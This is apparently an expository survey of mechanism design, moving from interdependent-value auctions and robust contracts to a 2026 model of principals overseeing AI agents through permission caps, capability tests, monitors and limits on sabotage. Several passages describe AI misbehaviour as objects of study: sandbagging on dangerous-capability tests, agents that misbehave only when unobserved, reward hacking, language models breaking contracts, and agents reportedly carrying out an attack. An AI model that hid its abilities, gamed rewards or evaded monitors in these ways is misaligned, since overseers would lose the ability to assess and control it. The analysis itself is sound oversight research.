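The theorem ensures only that honesty is one equilibrium. Suppose the first bidder has a signal of 10 and the second has a signal of 2. If the second bidder is certain he will lose, he could report 9 at no cost to himself. An honest first bidder would then win and pay 13.50 for an object worth 11. Chung and Ely (2019) note in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that auctions like this one generally don't give bidders dominant strategies.

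A stricter designer wants every equilibrium to produce the right outcome. Suppose a bidder knows that his rival has a signal of *s<sub>j</sub>* but reports *r<sub>j</sub>*. One of his best reports is

*s<sub>i</sub>* + (*s<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*)/2.

Against the false report of 9, his best report is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, which loses, as it should. His report is off by only half as much as his rival's. If no report is off by more than 8, then no best report is off by more than 4, and if both bidders realize this, by more than 2, and so on until only honest reports remain. The argument requires a small change to the auction so that every departure from the best report lowers a bidder's payoff, because otherwise a bidder who is sure to lose doesn't care what he reports.

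With *n* bidders and a weight of γ on each rival's signal, errors shrink only if |γ| < 1/(*n* − 1). Novikov reports that Bergemann and Morris derived this condition in a 2009 theorem. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium whenever γ is below 1. With a weight of 1/2, the auction meets the stricter condition with two bidders but not with three, because two rivals' errors of 8 each can justify an error of 8 in the opposite direction.

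If γ were above 1, even the weaker condition would fail. With γ at 1.5, a bidder with a signal of 10 would value the object at 19, and a bidder with a signal of 6 would value it at 21. The object should then go to the bidder with the lower signal, so the other bidder could win by understating his signal.

### Sellers who want revenue

The 2005 theorem does not explain why a revenue-maximizing seller should ignore bidders' beliefs. Ely and Chung pointed out in a 2004 working paper that Bergemann and Morris considered outcomes that depend only on payoff types, whereas the most profitable auction usually depends on beliefs as well. A seller who knows less about bidders' beliefs might even be expected to ask more about them.

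Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, consider a seller who knows the distribution of values but not the bidders' beliefs. Under a regularity condition on that distribution, they find beliefs for which no auction earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction. That auction earns the same whatever the bidders believe, so no other auction guarantees more. The dominant-strategy auction is also a best choice for a seller who is certain that the bidders hold the particular beliefs Chung and Ely find.

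In the example with values of 1 and 2, the critical beliefs are ordinary. A bidder with a value of 2 has the beliefs the seller expects, but a bidder with a value of 1 thinks his rival is equally likely to have either value. Suppose the seller offers an even bet, in which a bidder wins 1 if his rival reports 1 and loses 1 if his rival reports 2. A bidder with a value of 1 considers this fair. The seller gains 1/3 on average from bidders with a value of 2, but she loses 1/3 on average to those with a value of 1, who are just as common. Side bets therefore gain her nothing, and she can earn at most 1.50, the same as in the simple auction.

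Pham and Yamashita reach the same conclusion for a seller who knows that the bidders' priors are close to her own, no matter how close, but it can fail if she is sure that everybody has exactly the same prior. In *Informationally Robust Optimal Auction Design*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris keep a common prior and look for the auction with the highest worst-case revenue across all the information bidders might have and all equilibria.

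The regularity condition also matters. Ely and Chung show that for some distributions of values that violate the condition, no seller who maximizes expected revenue would choose a dominant-strategy auction, whatever she thought about the bidders' beliefs.

Yamashita and Zhu extend the argument to bidders whose values depend on each other's information. Under a similar regularity condition, ex post auctions still have the best guarantee if a bidder's types keep the same order whatever his rivals know. Types do keep the same order in the auction with signals, because a higher signal always means a higher value.

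When private information has two parts, the order of a bidder's types by value can change with his rival's estimate. Suppose a bidder's value is his estimate multiplied by his rival's, plus a personal benefit. One type has an estimate of 2 and no personal benefit, and another has an estimate of 1 and a benefit of 3. If the rival's estimate is 1, their values are 2 and 4, but if it is 5, their values are 10 and 8. Yamashita and Zhu show that in such cases the seller can generally find an auction that earns strictly more than the best ex post auction under all beliefs.

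Börgers's 2017 reply to Chung and Ely, *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, makes the dominance objection to worst-case design described earlier. Side bets show why a guarantee may not be enough to choose between mechanisms. A seller could keep the dominant-strategy auction and offer, for a fee, to arrange a bet between two bidders on a third bidder's value. She would collect the fee if the two disagreed about that value and lose nothing otherwise.

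Outside auctions, Zhou (2025) finds a similar justification for dominant-strategy voting rules when a group chooses between two alternatives and cannot use payments. These rules include generalized majority voting.

### Unknown beliefs and unknown actions

Carroll and Bergemann and Morris both ask a rule to work across a large set of environments, but they vary different things.

| | Carroll (2015) | Bergemann and Morris (2005) |
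|---|---|---|
| What the principal does not know | What else the agent can do | What the participants believe about each other |
| What the participants do | Take an action she cannot see | Report what they know |
| What she wants from the rule | The highest guaranteed profit | An acceptable outcome in every case |
| Main result | A share of output is best | The rule must be ex post incentive compatible, in separable environments |

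Bergemann and Morris ask a yes-or-no question: whether the designer can implement a rule for all beliefs. Carroll's client instead accepts that the consultant may do something unexpected and limits how much she can lose as a result.

The two models also differ in whether advance knowledge helps. In a separable environment, if the designer can implement a rule on every type space with a different mechanism for each, she can also do it with a single mechanism. Carroll's client, by contrast, could always beat the guarantee of the best single contract if she knew which actions were available to the consultant before writing a contract.

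Neither theorem solves both the problem of unknown beliefs and the problem of unknown actions. With only one consultant, interim and ex post incentive compatibility coincide, but the client still does not know what the consultant can do.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris take up hidden actions in their 2026 paper. To cover hidden actions, the 2005 framework would have to include in each participant's payoff type the actions available to him, along with each action's cost and the probability that it produces each output. The designer would have to allow for every possible set of actions that contains the known ones. Payments would have to depend on output as well as on reports, and satisfy limited liability. With several agents, each agent's belief type would also have to include what he thinks the others can do.

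The incentive conditions would have to change too. Giving the agent a reason to report honestly would no longer be enough, because he could still ignore the action the designer recommended. He could also combine a false report with a different action, so the rule would have to make all of these deviations unprofitable.

Even then, the designer could not ensure a fixed action. Suppose she wants the consultant to do his usual work whenever he can. If he also had a method that took no effort and gave the same odds of each output, he would use that instead under any contract based on output. She would therefore need a different goal, such as Carroll's guaranteed profit.

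If she asks the consultant what he can do and lets his contract depend on the answer, she is in effect offering him a menu of contracts. Carroll showed that a menu without lotteries guarantees her no more than the best single contract.

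## Agents whose abilities and aims are both unknown

Carroll's client may not know everything the consultant can do, but she knows that he wants money and dislikes effort. A principal who employs an AI agent may not know even that much. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper by Bergemann and colleagues dated September 2026, takes up this harder problem, in which the principal is unsure both what the agent can do and what it wants.

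Developers train AI systems instead of specifying their behavior step by step, so they learn what a system can do only after training it. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, concerns an attack on another company. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, but only after the company had disclosed it. This is evidence that developers do not know everything their systems can do, but not that the agents deliberately hid anything.

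### What the agent knows and the principal does not

An agent's type, *t*, has four parts: the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before it acts. The agent knows its own type, but the principal has only a probability distribution over the possible types.

The agent first reports its type. The principal responds with a plan that recommends an action for each piece of information the agent might receive. The agent then receives its information privately and takes any action it is capable of. It gets its own payoff from that action, plus a reward that the principal has fixed in advance for each combination of report and action. The principal can prohibit a combination by setting its reward to minus infinity.

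Bergemann and colleagues count as a report any earlier behavior on which the principal bases her rules, such as a statement, a test score or the agent's conduct during a trial period.

An agent can hide an ability, as when a consultant who can program fails a programming test on purpose, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks, because it would fail the test. In the model, one type can claim to be another only if it can pass every test the other can pass. It must be able to take all the same actions, and its information must be at least as good. Tests give no such evidence about aims, since a consultant who plans to sell the client's data can say that he does not.

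Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and others in which language models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities but kept their scores on tests of general ability. Sandbagging can arise without a plan, because if developers retrain every system they catch misbehaving, the systems that survive may be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

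The assumption that no agent can fake an ability holds only for some tests. A weak agent that has already seen the answers can pass a test of knowledge, and the principal would then overestimate what it can do.

### Why honesty and obedience have to be secured together

The revelation principle means the principal does not have to search through every possible interview, test and reward scheme. If she can bring about some behavior with one round of communication, she can also do it by asking the agent for its type, recommending a plan, and choosing rewards that make it best for the agent to answer honestly and follow the plan.

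This holds because, for any complicated scheme, the principal can work out what message each type would send and what it would do next. The principal can then ask for the type directly, send that message on the agent's behalf and recommend the same actions. An agent that can pass for a less able one could also have sent the less able agent's message under the original scheme. If it would not have gained by sending that message, it does not gain by lying about its type. The result ensures only that honesty and obedience are among the agent's best choices, so an indifferent agent might still do something else.

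The agent acts after it reports, so it can misreport and then disobey. Suppose the client does not know whether the consultant can program. If he says he can, she locks her customer database and rewards him with 15 for building a tool. If he says he cannot, she rewards him with 10 for a memo and leaves the database unlocked, because copying it takes programming. A copy is worth 20 to a consultant who can program, and none of his actions takes effort.

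| What a consultant who can program reports | Payoff if he follows the plan | Best payoff if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| That he can program | 15 | 0 |
| That he cannot program | 10 | 20 |

The consultant does best by lying about his ability and then copying the database. A client who checks for lies and disobedience separately will miss this, because an honest consultant gains nothing by disobeying, and one who lies but then writes the memo earns 5 less than he would by being honest. The client should therefore lock the database whatever he reports. This does not hurt a consultant who really cannot program, and it removes the incentive to pretend for one who can.

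*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model to an agent that reports and acts repeatedly, so that its behavior affects what the principal permits later. Tian distinguishes capability, what the agent can do, from authorization, what the principal lets it do. Here too, the principal has to compare honesty with each possible lie followed by the best action the agent could then take.

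### What rewards can bring about

A policy assigns an action to each type and each piece of private information. Bergemann and colleagues give an exact test of whether rewards that depend only on the report and the action can implement a policy. The test has one condition for obedience and one for honesty.

For obedience, take a single type *t*. Write *U<sub>t</sub>*(*a*, *s*) for its own expected payoff from action *a* after information *s*, and *a<sub>k</sub>* for the action the policy assigns after *s<sub>k</sub>*. For every cycle *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>K</sub>* that returns to its starting point, the policy must satisfy

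Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*U<sub>t</sub>*(*a<sub>k</sub>*, *s<sub>k</sub>*) − *U<sub>t</sub>*(*a*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, *s<sub>k</sub>*)] ≥ 0.

Each term is what the agent loses by taking the action meant for the next piece of information in the cycle. Rewards cancel out of the sum because the agent takes the same actions over the whole cycle either way, only after different information. If the sum were negative, then under any rewards the agent would gain from at least one of these switches.

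Suppose the agent observes a state θ and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so it would like its action to exceed the state by a bias *b*. For two states, the sum comes to

2(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>)(θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>).

The condition therefore requires only that the action does not fall as the state rises, whatever the bias. A principal who knows *b* and wants the action to equal the state can achieve this by subtracting 2*b* from the reward for each unit of action.

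For honesty, let *G<sub>t</sub>*(*t′*) be the value to type *t* of the rewards meant for type *t′*, assuming that *t* then takes whatever action suits it best. This assumption is what covers the consultant who lies and then copies the database. For every cycle of types in which each can pass for the next,

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*G*<sub>*t<sub>k</sub>*</sub>(*t<sub>k</sub>*) − *G*<sub>*t<sub>k</sub>*</sub>(*t*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)] ≥ 0.

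This condition can fail when the principal does not know the agent's aims. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent can take any action, and its bias is either 0.1 or 0.4. To make the action equal the state, the principal would subtract 0.2 per unit of action from an agent that reports a bias of 0.1, and 0.8 from one that reports 0.4, and forbid actions below 0 or above 1. An agent with a bias of 0.4 would then gain 0.381 by reporting 0.1. The principal could offset this with a fixed reward of 0.381 for reporting 0.4, but an agent with a bias of 0.1 would then gain 0.162 by reporting 0.4, so no fixed rewards make both agents report truthfully.

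Differences in ability are easier to handle. If a strong agent can imitate a weak one but not the reverse, the two types do not form a cycle, and the honesty condition holds automatically. The principal can attach a large reward to the harder test because the weak agent cannot collect it.

### A permission cap for a biased agent

Principals cannot always fine-tune rewards. Someone who lets an AI agent use her computer, for example, may only be able to allow or forbid each kind of action. In their first example, Bergemann and colleagues therefore give the principal a permission cap, the highest action she allows, which could represent a spending limit.

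The principal wants the action *a* to match the state θ, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and she loses (*a* − θ)². Only the agent sees θ. With a bias of 0.25 and no cap on the action, the agent always overshoots by 0.25, so the principal loses 0.25² = 0.0625.

With a cap of 0.75, the agent still overshoots by 0.25 whenever the state is below 0.5. When the state is higher, the agent takes the highest action allowed, 0.75. Its error there ranges evenly from 0.25 too high to 0.25 too low, so the average squared error is about 0.021. Across both halves of the range of states, the average squared error is about 0.042, a third less than without the cap.

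The best cap is 1 − *b*. A cap *ā* forces the agent to take the same action in every state above *ā* − *b*. The best single action for those states is their average, (1 + *ā* − *b*)/2, which equals *ā* when *ā* = 1 − *b*. The loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias | Loss without a cap | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
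| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

A principal who ignored the agent and always chose 0.5 would lose 0.0833. An agent with a bias of 0.5 is therefore of no use to her, even with the best cap. Without a cap, an agent with a bias above about 0.29 would be worse than no agent.

### When tests of ability help

Suppose now that the principal does not know the agent's ability, *c*, the highest action it can take. She does know how the agent's bias, *b*, varies with ability, so if she knew *c*, she would also know *b*. She would then cap the agent's action at 1 − *b*, or leave the agent unrestricted if it could not reach that level.

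Bergemann and colleagues prove their result for a continuous range of abilities, but an example with two equally likely agents shows how it works. The weaker agent can reach 0.8 and the stronger agent can reach 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4.

| Caps | Weaker agent's cap | Stronger agent's cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with ability, one cap for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.0468 |
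| Bias falls with ability, caps based on a test | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.0417 |
| Bias rises with ability, one cap for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.0468 |
| Bias rises with ability, caps based on a test, stronger agent honest | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0423 |
| Bias rises with ability, caps based on a test, stronger agent pretends to be weak | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0490 |

If more able agents are less biased, the principal wants to give the stronger agent more freedom. The weaker agent would like that freedom too, but it cannot pass the test. The stronger agent has no reason to fail on purpose, because failing would bring a tighter cap. The principal therefore does as well as if she knew both ability and bias.

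If bias rises with ability, the principal wants to restrict the stronger agent more, and that agent will deliberately fail the test to avoid this. The stronger agent has no reason to pretend only if its cap is at least as loose as the weaker agent's. The principal wants the opposite, so the best she can do is set the same cap for both and ignore the test. If she naively used the test, she would do worse than if she had never given it, because the stronger agent would fail it and get a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.71.

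Bias might also be highest at middling ability. The best policy then sets one cap for agents in a middle range of ability and a looser cap for the most able, who can prove they are not in that range.

The discouraging result for rising bias depends on the principal being able to set only caps. A cap of 0.6 instead of 0.8 lowers the stronger agent's payoff by about 0.099. If the principal could add a fixed reward of 0.1 for passing the test, the stronger agent would pass and accept the tighter cap, and the average loss would fall to 0.0423.

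The principal must also know whether bias rises or falls with ability. If she believes it falls when it rises, she gives the weaker agent a cap of 0.6 and the stronger one a cap of 0.9. Her average loss is then about 0.064, compared with 0.047 from a single cap. The theory does not establish which belief is right.

### Average bias and uncertainty about bias

In their second example, every agent is fully able, and the principal is unsure only about its bias. Tests cannot help her here, because an agent with one bias can always claim to have another. As long as the possible biases are not too large, a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permitted actions. The best cap is

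1 − √(*b̄*² + σ²),

where *b̄* is the average bias and σ² is its variance. Bergemann and colleagues call a low variance "interpretability", on the view that developers who understand a system better are less uncertain about its aims. The formula treats squared average bias and variance as interchangeable, so a principal who is more worried about either should tighten the cap in the same way.

However, average bias and variance affect the principal's loss differently. The table compares an agent whose bias is certain with one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.15 above or below the same average.

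| Average bias | Loss if the bias is certain | Loss if the bias is uncertain | Cost of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0180 | 0.0296 | 0.0116 |
| 0.25 | 0.0417 | 0.0468 | 0.0051 |
| 0.35 | 0.0653 | 0.0639 | −0.0015 |

Without a cap, the uncertainty would always increase the principal's loss by 0.0225, which is the variance. With the best cap the increase is smaller, and it is smallest when the average bias is high, because the agent then has little freedom to misuse. Reducing average bias therefore makes reducing uncertainty more valuable, and vice versa, so alignment and interpretability are complements in this sense.

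In the last row, the principal prefers a way of training that produces an agent with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.5 to one that reliably produces a bias of 0.35. If the bias is 0.2, she benefits from a fairly well-behaved agent, and if it is 0.5, the cap limits the damage. She would still do better if she could find out which bias the agent had before setting the cap, because her average loss would fall from 0.0639 to 0.0563.

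### Using one agent to check another

A principal with two agents may be able to use each agent's report to check the other's. If each type of agent has different beliefs about the other agent, she can reward each agent according to how well its report predicts the other's. This resembles the side bets in the auction that took the bidders' whole surplus. Because the rewards are free, she can make them large enough to outweigh any gain from lying, and so get the agents to do anything they are capable of. Like the side bets, the scheme is fragile because it requires her to know the agents' beliefs in detail.

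Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak monitor that cannot do the work but can detect the stronger agent's bias. Suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the stronger agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and none otherwise. If the monitor can choose the rewards, it makes the agent overshoot by 0.1, and the principal always loses 0.01. If it can only approve the agent's work or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5, it approves everything, and she loses 0.09*p*. If it can choose which actions to permit, she loses about 0.003 + 0.061*p*. She should therefore let the monitor only approve or replace the work when *p* is below about 9%, choose the permitted actions when *p* is between that and about 12%, and choose the rewards when *p* is higher.

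A better menu of rewards makes the stronger agent choose the action that exactly matches the state, even if the principal knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If the monitor misstates the agent's bias, the rewards tempt the agent into an extreme action that the monitor hates. This threat deters misreporting only if the principal permits the extreme action, which would be reckless if the action could do serious harm.

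### How the problem differs from Carroll's

Unlike Carroll's principal, this principal has a prior over abilities and aims and maximizes her average payoff, so she has no protection if the prior is wrong. If she is certain that the bias is 0.25 but it is really 0.5, a cap of 0.75 leaves her with a loss of about 0.109, which is more than she would lose without the agent.

Under Carroll's criterion, the principal would set a cap of 0.5. Her expected loss from a fully able agent with an upward bias is then at most 0.0833, however large the bias, and no other cap gives as good a guarantee. But if the bias is 0.25, her expected loss is 0.0625, compared with 0.0417 under the best cap for that bias. Bergemann and colleagues leave robustness to unknown abilities, in Carroll's sense, for future work.

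Carroll asks how much of the output the principal should give up. Here the principal loses nothing by rewarding the agent, so the question is whether any rewards can produce the behavior the principal wants.

The principal can also forbid actions, but Carroll's client cannot forbid the consultant to send an old report if she has never thought of that possibility. The 2026 model avoids this problem by assuming that the principal knows all the possible actions but not which of them the agent can take. She could forbid every action her plan does not call for, but to enforce this she has to recognize an action when the agent takes it, and careless work may look the same to her as careful work.

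### Do AI systems respond to rewards?

The theory assumes that an AI agent has stable preferences and acts on them. Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to interpret this assumption. Taken literally, an AI system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. Preferences may instead be shorthand for consistent choices. In support, the paper cites studies in which GPT models passed standard tests of consistency and larger models chose more consistently. Finally, the assumption may describe future systems, since market competition should eliminate agents that others can exploit.

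None of these readings fully establishes that an agent will respond to a promised reward. Training can leave a system with habits that earned rewards without making it want more of them. A system can also choose consistently without caring about the reward on offer. Bergemann and colleagues concede that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so their results may hold only for the instructions used.

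Direct evidence is thin and mixed. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two language models 240 times on 60 tasks with checkable answers. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources the models actually received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. Su treats such resources as a kind of pay, but more computing power would help a system whatever its aims, so the improvement is weak evidence of motivation. The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest effect from describing incentives.

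Other experiments find behavior closer to what standard theory predicts. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Kirshner and others in which language models played both principal and agent. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and they came closer to the theoretical equilibrium when they deliberated more. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models broke contracts when doing so was to their advantage. Prohibitions in the prompt and the prospect of repeated dealings reduced these breaches, but often also substantially reduced what the contracts achieved. A self-interested agent would behave in much the same way, but so might a system that imitates the self-interested people in its training data.

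A developer can also train an agent to respond to a contract. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds with an agent that had learned to choose its best response, and ended up offering a share close to the one the theory recommends. This shows that the theory can describe an AI system built to fit its assumptions, but a system trained for other purposes might behave differently.

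Even where training does make a system follow rewards, larger rewards are not always better. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as maximizing its reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behavior. Suppose the model originally gives a biased answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for the biased answer and 2 for the neutral one raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. An unlimited reward for the neutral answer would eliminate the biased one, but pushing a model so far from its original behavior risks reward hacking, in which it earns high rewards with bad or incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues therefore cap rewards, even though rewards may cost the principal no money.

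An agent might also respond to pay but misjudge what its actions will do. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a principal who knows how the environment works and an agent with a mistaken picture of it. The principal has to write contracts that appeal to the agent's mistaken beliefs. In the simulations, she promised more than she would have promised a well-informed agent but paid less, because the agent overestimated how often it would earn the payments. The 2026 framework can accommodate some of these mistakes because it allows the agent's beliefs about the state to differ from the principal's, but it requires them to agree on how informative the agent's private signals are.

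In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) questions whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which were designed for people, will work on AI systems. They may not, because these systems make decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a large scale. Economists also design incentives for people without knowing how the brain makes choices, but they have long experience of how people respond to pay and much less of how AI systems do.

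These objections apply less to permissions than to rewards. A spending limit built into the software holds whether or not the agent cares about money. The principal still needs some idea of what the agent will do within the limit, and the formula for the best cap assumes that the agent's bias is constant. If the agent behaves erratically, the cap still blocks every action above it, but 1 − *b* may no longer be the best cap.

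## How much usefulness to give up for less harm

The Alignment Project is a fund of over £15 million for research on controlling and aligning AI systems. AISI hopes applicants will take up its question about sabotage, which is how to trade a model's usefulness for a lower probability of harm. No published paper appears to answer this question for a principal who does not know what actions the agent can take. Bergemann and colleagues, who have a grant from the fund, come close by studying which actions to permit, but their principal has a prior and knows every action that might exist.

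Existing theory gives partial answers, which depend on whether the principal can assign a probability to sabotage and whether she cares about her average loss or about how often harm occurs.

### A price for possible damage

Suppose the client can restrict the consultant, for example by making him work on a copy of her database. The restriction lowers the damage bound *L*, but it also lowers *m*, the mean output of his work. Carroll does not say how much output she should give up, but differentiating the guarantee with damage, *m* + *c* − 2√(*c*(*m* + *L*)), gives an answer. At the best share α, a unit of mean output adds 1 − α to the guarantee. A unit of possible damage subtracts α, because the client pays the consultant his share of *L* whatever he produces. To reduce *L* by one unit, she should therefore give up at most

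α/(1 − α)

units of mean output.

With a damage bound of 44, the best share is 41.7% and the price is about 0.71. The best share changes as the restriction tightens, so for a large restriction she has to compare the guarantees directly. Her guarantee without a restriction is 5. The table shows how far the restricted consultant's mean output can fall, with his cost still at 25, before her guarantee drops below 5.

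| Damage bound *L* | Lowest mean output worth accepting | Output given up per unit of damage avoided, from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 100 | – |
| 33 | 91.6 | 0.76 |
| 21 | 81.0 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 52.4 | 1.64 |

A restriction that cuts *L* from 44 to 21 is therefore worthwhile if mean output stays above about 81.

The amount of output worth giving up to avoid a unit of damage rises down the table, so a partial restriction can be the worst choice. Suppose avoiding each unit of damage reduces output by exactly one unit. The guarantee is 5 with no restriction, but only 3 with a halfway restriction, where *L* is 22 and mean output is 78. If the client eliminates the damage altogether, mean output falls to 56 but the guarantee rises to 6.17. A halfway restriction does badly because she loses output while still paying the consultant a large share of the remaining *L*.

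How much output the client should give up to reduce *L* also depends on the cost of effort. If the work cost the consultant 1 instead of 25, she should give up only 0.09 units of output to reduce *L* from 44 by one unit. If it cost him 81 and *L* were 1, she should give up output at a rate of about 8.6 units per unit of *L*. The rate is high because she already has to promise him so much of the output.

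Some precautions make the work harder instead of less productive. If a safety procedure cuts *L* from 44 to 21 and leaves mean output at 100, the client should accept it only if the consultant's cost stays below about 34.8. She would give up 19 units of output for the same protection but accept less than 10 units of extra cost to the consultant, because a higher cost also forces her to offer him a larger share.

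Preventing harm is worth more when the harm is not recorded in output. To remove a possible recorded loss of 21, the client should accept a fall in mean output from 100 to about 79. If the loss is unrecorded, she should accept a fall to 49. Unrecorded harm reduces her guarantee one for one, while each unit of mean output she gives up reduces it by only half a unit at first.

These trade-offs between usefulness and harm apply only to restrictions that limit the damage from actions nobody has thought of. Having the consultant work on a copy of the database does this, because nothing done to the copy affects the original. A list of forbidden commands may leave *L* unchanged.

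### Average loss and the frequency of harm

The exchange rate contains no probabilities, so it is not a direct answer to AISI's question about the probability of harm. The contract also does little to keep harm rare.

If the damage bound is 21 and the highest output is 200, the best share is 45.5%, which gives the consultant a rent of 30 from working and guarantees the client 15 on average. Suppose he also has a costless action that produces 200 slightly more than 30% of the time and −21 otherwise. He will choose it, and the client will suffer the full damage about 70% of the time. Her average is still about 15 because the output of 200 the rest of the time makes up for the losses.

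A larger share doesn't help much. Even if she gave the consultant all the output above −21, he might still cause the full damage 57% of the time. A higher top output makes the problem worse. If the gamble could pay 2,000 instead of 200, he could cause the full damage almost 97% of the time under the 45.5% share.

The general limit is simple. Let *R* be the consultant's rent from known work and *W* the most the contract can ever pay him. If he gets nothing when he causes harm, an action that does so with probability *p* pays him at most (1 − *p*)*W*. He will not accept less than *R*, so

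*p* ≤ 1 − *R*/*W*.

To make harm rarer, the client has to raise the agent's secure earnings relative to his highest possible pay. She could pay him nothing after any loss, 50 for a harmless output below 100, and about 83 for an output of 100 or more. His rent from working is then 50, so harm can occur at most 40% of the time. The cap on his pay matters because it removes the extra reward that a linear contract gives for exceptional results.

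This contract leaves the client 25 when the consultant works, compared with 45 under the 45.5% share. It also makes her guaranteed average much worse, because an unknown action that produced 100 occasionally and nothing otherwise would earn him slightly more than 50, and she would lose almost 50. A client who wants few incidents therefore needs a different contract from one who wants a good average.

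No affordable contract makes harm very rare in the worst case. If the consultant works, his rent is at least 25 below his highest pay, *W*, so the limit on *p* cannot be lower than 25/*W*. The work produces 100, but keeping the probability of harm below 10% requires a top payment of at least 250, and keeping it below 1% requires at least 2,500. Only a principal whose rewards are free, as in the 2026 model of AI agents, could promise that much.

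The client might instead count each incident as an extra loss. If she would pay 23 to avoid an incident, on top of the 21 it destroys, she should use the contract for a damage bound of 44, applied to output minus this extra loss. Her average loss then includes her dislike of incidents, but the limit on their frequency falls only from 70% to 66%. If she would pay more than about 35 to avoid an incident, her guarantee is negative and she should not hire him.

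### Limiting how many cases an agent can affect

A restriction can directly limit how often harm occurs. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a hospital that asks an AI system which patients to treat. The system may be aligned and report truthfully, or misaligned and try to do as much damage as possible. A correct treatment is worth 1, an unnecessary one −1, and no treatment 0.

The hospital chooses which patient attributes the AI system can use. It knows how common each attribute is and how many patients need treatment, but not how the attributes are related to the need for treatment. The AI system reports a relationship, and the hospital treats any group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. A false report has to fit the known totals, or the hospital will detect it.

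Suppose 30% of patients need treatment. Without the AI system, the hospital treats nobody. It could let the system use an attribute that separates 10% of patients from the rest. At best, all of those 10% need treatment and the hospital gains 0.1 per patient in the population; at worst, none of them do and it loses 0.1. The AI system cannot get the other 90% treated, because at least half of them, or 45% of the population, would have to need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 30% of the population does.

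The attribute therefore caps the frequency of harm at 10%, whatever the AI system's objective. A cap of 20% would double both the possible gain and the possible loss. Because both are proportional to the cap, a hospital that maximizes its average payoff has no reason to choose an intermediate cap. It should let the AI system influence 30% of patients if the probability of misalignment is below one half, and give it no influence if the probability is higher. If an unnecessary treatment reduced the payoff by 9 instead of 1, the threshold would be a 10% probability of misalignment.

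The choice is less stark when the numbers of patients who do and do not need treatment are closer. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute divides all patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A misaligned system can claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment, which fits the known total. The hospital would then treat that 60%, and possibly none of them would need it. The hospital can prevent this by using an attribute that isolates slightly less than 20% of patients, because the remaining group is then too large for half of its members to need treatment.

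| Probability of misalignment | Best policy when 40% need treatment | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Attribute that isolates 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Attribute that isolates just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Above 1/2 | No attribute | 0 | 0 |

As a hospital with several groups of patients grows more worried, it should restrict the AI system one group at a time. Among the groups where between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, it should start with those furthest from 50%, because a restriction there gives up the least usefulness.

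Of existing work, this comes closest to answering AISI's question, since it shows how much benefit the hospital gives up for each reduction in harm. But the hospital can enforce its cap because it makes the final decision and knows how many patients need treatment. An AI system that acts for itself might cause harm outside the cases assigned to it. The best case also assumes that the attribute identifies need perfectly, so a real hospital would probably gain less from trusting an aligned system.

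### Paying to deter a possible saboteur

A client who can assign a probability to sabotage can compare the cost of deterring it with the loss that deterrence prevents. Suppose the consultant's work now produces 100 for certain at a cost of 25. With probability *q*, he can instead sabotage the client, which gains him 40 and costs her 56. Only he knows whether he can do this.

If she pays 25 for an output of 100, a consultant who can't sabotage her works and she keeps 75. One who can sabotage her does so, because he gains 40 from it and nothing from working. Her expected profit is 75(1 − *q*) − 56*q*, or 75 − 131*q*. If she pays 65, work is worth 40 to him after his cost, so even a potential saboteur works (breaking the tie in her favor). She then keeps 35 for certain. Paying 65 is better when

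*q* > 40/131 ≈ 0.31.

The principal has to pay the extra 40 to every consultant, including those who could never hurt her, so deterring sabotage is worthwhile only if it is fairly likely. She could instead make sabotage impossible by restricting the consultant.

| Probability that he can sabotage her | Profit if she pays 25 | Profit if she pays 65 | Most output worth giving up to make sabotage impossible |
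|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.69 | 35 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 61.90 | 35 | 13.10 |
| 20% | 48.80 | 35 | 26.20 |
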